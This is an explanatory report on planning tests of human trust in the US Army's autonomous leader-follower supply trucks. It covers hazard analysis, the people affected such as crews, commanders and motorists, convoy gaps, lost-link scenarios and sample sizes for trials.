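1. Divide the concept of operations into phases, and list everyone the system can affect in each phase, including people who won't know it is there.
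2. For each person, state who depends on whom, and for what.
3. Name the failure that would harm that person, and ask whether too much or too little trust would make it worse.
4. Choose participants who know as much about the system as that person will, and no more.
5. Choose the most realistic setting that is safe for them.
6. Choose a measure and a threshold before the trial.
7. Assign the test to a stage: developmental test, operational test or training.

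A planner should finish the list of people before anyone designs a trial. If the planner starts with a convenient trial, such as laps of a test track with the manufacturer's own drivers, it will test only the people who happen to be there.

Step 3 is difficult because people tend to list failures they have already seen. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. For each control action, the analyst asks what happens if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these.

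The lead crew's order to halt the convoy can go wrong in several ways. If the crew doesn't give the order, a truck may hit a child who has stepped between the sixth and seventh trucks. If the crew gives it at the wrong moment, the column may stop across a railway line. If the halt comes too late, the first follower may run into a fallen tree. If the halt ends too soon, a truck may start rolling while a soldier is checking its tyres. An ordinary brake test would probably reveal only the late halt.

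The guidebook describes a team that used STPA before flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous. STPA gives no probabilities, however, and its results depend heavily on the experts who take part.

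### The Army's convoy trucks

Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan led the US Army to look for trucks that could carry supplies without soldiers inside. In 2017 it set up a demonstration called Expedient Leader Follower, which put autonomy kits on the Oshkosh Palletized Load System, a heavy flatbed truck. Shephard Media's *Oshkosh to integrate PLS vehicles with autonomous technology* describes a $49 million contract for the first 70 kits, with an option for up to 150.

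Army Times' *Robot truck convoys?* (2021) reports that the convoy usually had one crewed truck leading nine followers. The leader left a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs", which the followers traced using kits that operated their throttle, brakes and steering. If something blocked the road, a soldier could take over a truck, drive it around the obstacle and return it to the route. By late 2021 the Army had fitted kits to 80 trucks. Sixty of them were with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, whose soldiers had ridden along for at least 2,000 unmanned miles.

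Every month the company ran a training mission of three to five days and told the developers what to change. Soldiers asked for grid lines on the remote-driving cameras and got them 90 days later. The feedback was fast and useful, but all of it came from the crews. Army Times also reports that the followers couldn't stop at a stop sign or turn left on their own, which kept the convoy off civilian roads and out of towns. Drivers and pedestrians would have minded these limitations most, but the company didn't consult them during the monthly missions.

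The Army stopped developing its own system in 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down 'leader-follower' robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023), it paid the contractors to wind down the work, returned the trucks to ordinary use and began looking for commercial kits. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) reports that in December the Army announced agreements worth $14.8 million with three companies for four prototypes each. Only Carnegie Robotics and Forterra remained by February 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025), Major General Michelle Donahue expects the trucks to raise a division's sustained throughput by 50 per cent on "varied and unpredictable routes".

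Carnegie won, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. The Army aims to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027, about spring 2027. Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* gives an older schedule, with the first prototypes in early fiscal 2028. The latest public step seems to be a notice of 3 June 2026, reproduced in SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026), in which the Army asks Carnegie to propose terms for a ten-year production contract. No award seems to have become public by early December.

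The notice lists three modes, and soldiers have a different relationship with the truck in each. In a convoy, the lead crew and the follower trucks are partners. When a soldier drives the truck by remote control, it depends on her for almost everything and is hardly autonomous. When the truck follows a pre-planned route on waypoints, it has no lead crew, and the relationship is command. The label "partnership" is therefore correct only for the convoy mode. A pedestrian's relationship with the truck is the same in all three modes.

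### Who is on the route

For the convoy mode, the first two steps might produce a list like this:

| Phase | Who is affected | What they depend on the trucks for |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Soldiers on foot among the trucks | That no truck moves |
| Open road | Lead crew | That every follower keeps up |
| Open road | Motorists behind | That the last truck brakes smoothly |
| Town | Pedestrians, drivers at junctions | That each truck gives way when it should |
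| Ambush or obstacle | Lead crew, guards | That the followers stop, or leave when told to |
| Arrival | The unit waiting for supplies | That all the cargo is there |
| All phases | Commander | That reports of progress are true |

Strausberger's slide on the convoy mentions the crew, the traffic and the pedestrians, but not the commander who sends the convoy out and plans a battle around its arrival. If each of the nine followers independently has a 95 per cent chance of completing a run, all nine arrive in only $0.95^9$, or 63 per cent, of runs. A commander who hears that the trucks are "95 per cent reliable" and expects nearly every convoy to arrive complete overtrusts the convoy, even though he has the right figure for each truck. Testers can ask him how many of the next ten convoys will arrive complete, to which a good answer is six.

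The unit waiting for supplies doesn't fit neatly into any of the three relationships. It neither commands the trucks nor works with them, and it may never see them on the road, but if the missing truck carried its ammunition, it is in serious trouble. Its interests largely overlap with the commander's, so it may not need its own test. It still needs to be on the list, because it may care about one particular truck while the commander cares about how many of the ten arrive.

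The list also shows how quickly a person's relationship to the convoy can change. A member of the lead crew is a partner while she sits in the cab. When she climbs out to look at a follower's tyres, she is a pedestrian beside a 20-tonne machine, and her training in the cab may make her less careful around it than a stranger. To test this situation, testers first place a dummy beside the truck and try to set the convoy moving. Soldiers take part only after the testers have disabled the engine.

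### What a line of trucks does that a single truck doesn't

Porter and colleagues want testers to look for emergent behaviour, which appears only when several autonomous agents interact. In a well-known convoy example, each truck brakes slightly more than the one ahead, so a small change of speed at the front becomes a large one at the back.

Suppose each follower exaggerates the slowdown ahead of it by 10 per cent. When the leader slows by 2 metres a second, the first follower slows by 2.2, which nobody would notice. The ninth slows by $2 \times 1.1^9$, or 4.7. If each follower exaggerates by 20 per cent instead, the ninth slows by 10.3, and the motorist behind it has to brake hard for no visible reason.

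A company with four prototypes can run only three followers behind a leader. If each follower slows by 10 per cent more than the truck ahead, the last one slows by 2.7 metres a second, so the trial looks fine. Testers can measure the increase from truck to truck on those four and simulate the other six, but they should confirm the result with a full column before anyone outside the convoy drives behind one. The lead crew can't check this from the front, where the ride is smoothest.

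### A gap that helps the convoy and confuses drivers

The distance between trucks affects everyone on the list, and they prefer different distances. A short gap keeps other vehicles from cutting in and lets the lead crew see more of the convoy. The commander may prefer a long gap, so that one bomb doesn't hit two trucks. A driver waiting at a junction wants either no gap or one long enough to drive through.

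Take ten trucks, each 11 metres long, at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour):

| Gap between trucks | Length of column | Time to pass a junction | Opening between trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres | 245 metres | 12 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| 60 metres | 650 metres | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 160 metres | 1,550 metres | 78 seconds | 8 seconds |

If a car needs 6 seconds to cross, the 8-second opening is long enough and the 0.75-second one is too short. The 3-second opening is the worst for the car's driver because she may take the first truck for a lone vehicle and pull out in front of the second. A human truck driver might see her edging forward and lift off the throttle. Whether a follower would do so depends on its software, and the older kits only copied the leader.

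Short gaps can also be dangerous, because they may be safe only while the radio works. Suppose two trucks are 15 metres apart when the leader brakes hard. The leader stops in 40 metres, but the heavily loaded follower needs 50. If the follower learns of the braking by radio in 0.2 seconds, it travels another 4 metres before it reacts and stops 1 metre short of the leader. If it has to detect the braking with its own sensors, which takes 0.5 seconds, it travels 10 metres before it reacts. It would then need a gap of 20 metres, so it hits the leader.

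Testers shouldn't average these results. If a gap satisfies 95 per cent of crews and frightens 40 per cent of drivers, a combined score would hide the drivers' problem. Each group needs its own threshold, and a gap passes only if it meets all of them. If no single gap does, the concept of operations has to change. The convoy could close up in towns and spread out on open roads, or soldiers could hold the traffic at junctions. Testers would then have to examine the change too, because a column that closes from 60 metres to 15 on the edge of a town passes through several awkward gaps on the way.

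The cheapest way to start testing how drivers respond is in a driving simulator, with people who have never encountered the convoy. Testers show some of them a crewed convoy and others a driverless one at the same gap, then compare how many begin to pull out. Detecting a small difference takes several hundred encounters, as it does with pedestrians who hesitate in front of trucks.

### When a follower loses its link

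Suppose the fifth truck stops receiving data from the leader. Until then, the truck and the crew were in a partnership, because the crew could halt the truck or steer it around an obstacle, and their mission depended on it. Now nothing the crew does affects the truck until somebody reaches it, so for now it doesn't depend on them at all, though they still need its cargo. On Strausberger's diagram, the pair has moved from the symmetric middle to the command side, where the person needs the system, even though nobody can give this truck an order.

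The truck's most important relationship is now with whoever is driving behind it. That driver may hit the truck if it stops in its lane, but if it keeps going, it does so unsupervised.

How long a follower can safely carry on after losing the link depends on its place in the column. If the trail arrives by radio, a follower already holds the stretch between itself and the leader. With 15-metre gaps, the fifth truck is 104 metres behind the leader, front to front, and can stop gently within that distance. The first follower has only 26 metres of trail. To stop within that, it would have to brake at 7.7 metres per second squared, which is probably more than a loaded truck can manage, so it must steer by its own sensors while it stops. Testers should therefore cut the link to the first follower, on a bend and preferably just before a junction, because cutting it to a truck in the middle of the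 column would miss this problem.

The crew also has to notice that a truck has dropped out. Army Times reports that soldiers protected the unarmed trucks, so a truck that drops out in hostile country has no guard. Suppose the commander won't accept a truck standing alone for more than three minutes. A soldier in full kit who covers 2 metres a second on foot can get back to it in that time from 360 metres away. After the link fails, the leader travels 20 metres every second until the crew reacts, then another 40 metres while braking. The fifth truck started 104 metres behind the leader and rolls about 100 metres before it stops, so those two distances roughly cancel out. The crew therefore has about 16 seconds to notice.

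This gives testers a threshold justified by the commander's needs, even though the crew takes the test. If the commander accepted six minutes, the crew would have 34 seconds. If he put a second crewed vehicle at the back of the convoy, the lead crew's reaction time would hardly matter for security, and the test could concentrate on the motorist.

When the link returns, the crew may think they are supervising the truck again while its software is still completing an emergency stop. For a few seconds, the crew and the software may each wait for the other to act. Testers can restore the link at random moments during the stop, ask the crew who has control, and check the answer against the truck's log.

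### How many people to test

Suppose the display in the lead truck keeps showing "following" for a while after a follower drops out. Engineers propose a new display that also shows how old each truck's last signal is. Testers stage dropouts in a simulator, with one group using the old display and another using the new one. They count an error whenever the person supervising the convoy drives on for more than 16 seconds without reacting. Both groups need the same workload, since busy people also miss dropouts. The testers expect errors in 30 per cent of trials with the old display and hope for 10 per cent with the new one.

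With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large, the number of independent trials in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 62$$

where $p_1$ is 0.3, $p_2$ is 0.1 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.2.

As with the pilots who flew many runs each, trials by the same person aren't independent, so the test needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many trials, where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's trials. With ten trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. Each group then needs about 230 trials, or 23 people.

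Ten dropouts each would make people unusually watchful, though. Fewer failures per person make the test more realistic but require more people:

| Staged dropouts per person | Trials per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 81 | 41 |
| 5 | 137 | 28 |
| 10 | 230 | 23 |
| 20 | 416 | 21 |

The last rows show that extra repetition gains little. Even with unlimited trials per person, testers would need at least 19 people per group, since $62 \times 0.3$ is 18.6. Giving each person two dropouts, hidden among many uneventful runs, looks like the best compromise if the programme can find 82 people. Two people who share the cab and watch the same display count as one.

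The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. If it were 0.5, a test with ten trials per person would need 35 people per group, so a small pilot study to measure the correlation is worthwhile.

Army experiments are often smaller than this. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers operated a mixed formation of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft through a two-week simulation. Their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. A sample of 13 is reasonable for studying workload but too small to rule out overtrust. If each soldier had faced one staged failure and all had caught it, the true rate of missed failures could still have been as high as about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

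Showing that one display is better than another also doesn't show that it is good enough. If the threshold is that at most 10 per cent of people miss a dropout, testers need 29 people in a row who catch it, or 46 with no more than one miss, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the display meets the threshold. The 10 per cent has to be agreed before the test, probably by the commander, because it is the commander's truck that will be left by the road if someone misses a dropout.

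### What the 2025 guidebook advises

The Department of Defense guidebook gives separate advice for each loop level, and a convoy needs all of it.

When a follower stops at an obstacle and proposes a way around it, the crew is in the loop. The guidebook advises concentrating on the interface and whether it shows people enough to make an informed decision. In a test, half the proposed routes could be bad ones, such as a detour over a bridge too weak for the truck. If crews approve the bad routes as often as the good ones, the display isn't showing them what they need.

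On an ordinary stretch of road, the crew is on the loop. The guidebook recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond effectively. These need separate scores. If a crew reacts 40 seconds after an anomaly begins, but the alert took 35 seconds to reach them, more training won't help much.

After a lost link, the crew is out of the loop. Tests at this level should establish that the truck works reliably and makes accurate decisions within the intent of its orders. The guidebook suggests that these tests may need more realistic and dynamic settings, while the other two levels often call for simulated or controlled ones. That makes sense, since no human will correct the truck's errors. But a realistic setting for a driverless truck includes people who haven't agreed to be there. Until the truck has a good record, the convoy tests have to use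 volunteers and decoy vehicles on a closed road to provide that realism.

The guidebook acknowledges that models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It gives several reasons. Current metrics rely on single-use test cases that don't treat humans and machines as partners. Reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in complicated situations. Nobody has a long history of operating such systems to learn from. This makes the 16-second threshold a little suspect, because it only limits how long the crew can take to notice a lost truck. A crew that stares at the display could meet it and still miss an ambush.

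The guidebook lists danger to bystanders among the risks of poor testing, and warns that testing is harder when a system interacts with untrained people. But its list of people affected by the teaming challenges, which includes testers, programme managers, commanders and operators, omits motorists and other bystanders.

For the partners, Porter and colleagues recommend adapting methods that behavioural scientists and sports statisticians already use to evaluate human teams, though only where the relationship really involves teaming. Statisticians in some sports judge a player by how the score changes when she is on the field. Testers could do something similar by sending the same lead crews on the same routes with nine followers on some days and nine human drivers on others. If deliveries improve with the followers but the lead crews arrive exhausted, the crews have taken on some of the drivers'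 work.

### Testing after acceptance

No trial of this size will find a failure that happens once in 10,000 journeys. A force that runs 50 convoys a day for 200 days a year makes 10,000 journeys, so it would see that failure about once a year. Rare but serious failures like this are one reason the guidebook recommends evaluating a system throughout its life, with constant monitoring in the field, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. These measures cost money and disrupt the unit's normal work.

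Cameras on the convoy's last truck could record how often motorists behind it brake hard. This would give testers evidence about observers at almost no cost and without a questionnaire. The guidebook warns about the privacy and security of data from fielded systems, and that warning clearly applies to a military truck's footage of civilian number plates.

Users also change what a system is for. In the guidebook's example, engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb to hit buildings, but crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles. The guidebook also describes a hypothetical driverless vehicle built for marked American roads and then sent to Britain, where traffic keeps left. Moving a convoy this way would change the observers more than the crew. British drivers would expect it to give way differently at a roundabout, and the lead crew might steer correctly while the followers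 misjudged traffic from the unfamiliar side. The planner should therefore revisit the list of people whenever the route, country or mode changes.

Software updates can also trigger retesting. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a change to how a system moves between operating states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The directive doesn't cover unarmed trucks, but the guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to all autonomous systems. Suppose an update lets a truck switch to waypoints when it loses its link, instead of stopping. The new behaviour may be safer for the cargo but more dangerous for the motorist. Testers should repeat the lost-link trials but probably don't need to repeat the loading trials.

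### Who tests trust

Strausberger left open who should test trust, but he wanted an official policy that divides the work among developmental testers, operational testers and trainers. The 2025 guidebook doesn't provide one because organisational roles are outside its scope. Porter and colleagues think the "acquisition community" should assess whether troops will have calibrated trust, but that term covers nearly everyone involved in buying the system.

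The department's 2024 manual comes closest to an assignment, since it has operational testers assess how people and machines work together. That plainly includes the lead crew and arguably the commander, but it doesn't clearly include the motorist.

Operational testers may also have less help than they did when the manual came out. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the Pentagon's operational test office with about 46 staff, roughly half its previous number. The services' own test organisations still run most operational tests, so the main loss is probably independent review of their plans and results, where reviewers might have noticed that a plan left out observers.

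One sensible way to divide the work is by who could fix the problem. If crews miss a dropout because the display is out of date, engineers have to change the display, so developmental testers should look for that fault while a change is still cheap. If crews miss it only when they are tired, under fire and listening to two radios, the fault may not appear until operational test. If only new crews miss it, trainers can fix it, and they should measure trust at the end of the course and after each major update. Because trainers would be assessing their own teaching, operational testers should check a sample of their graduates.

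For the convoy, that division might look like this:

| Person | Harmful failure | Participants and setting | Measure and threshold | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead crew** | Drives on without a lost follower | Newly trained crews in a simulator, then on a range | Notices within 16 seconds; at most 10 per cent miss it | Developmental for the display, operational for the crew, then training |
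| **Commander** | Plans on trucks that won't arrive | Transport officers in an exercise | Predicts complete arrivals to within one convoy in ten | Operational |
| **Motorist** | Pulls out into a gap that is too short | Drivers new to the convoy, in a simulator, then at a closed junction | At most 5 percentage points more pull out than with a crewed convoy | Developmental, with monitoring after acceptance |
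| **Soldier on foot** | A truck moves while she is beside it | Dummies, then soldiers beside a truck with its engine disabled | Any unexpected order to move is a failure | Developmental, then training |

The thresholds are examples, and a programme would have to justify its own. A threshold can also distort the design once engineers aim for it. A display that sounds an alarm at every brief loss of radio signal would get crews to react within 16 seconds until they learned to ignore it. Testers should therefore count false alarms in the same trials.

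The stages are merging. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* describes a trial in Hawaii in November 2026, where soldiers tried uncrewed ground vehicles from six companies. The companies then had about 45 days to improve the vehicles, using feedback from the soldiers and the Army's test command, before an operational assessment. The officer in charge said he fully expected the vehicles to be better the next time he saw them.

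This schedule involves real users early and, in the Army's account, gives them the largest say in which companies advance. It also makes trust harder to measure, because the soldiers in the first trial formed their opinions on machines that have since changed. If the same soldiers return for the assessment, some may distrust the machine because of a fault that the company has fixed, and others may rely on a feature that has changed. Testers could use both returning and new soldiers and compare how well each group predicts the machine's behaviour, as after an update to a wingman's software.

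None of these arrangements makes clear who is responsible for observers. Soldiers can report a bad display to the developers, and a commander can refuse a convoy he doesn't trust. The driver at the junction can do neither, and she doesn't receive the unit's training. The programme manager therefore has to name someone at the start to represent her in test planning, with the power to object to a gap that the crew and the commander both like.
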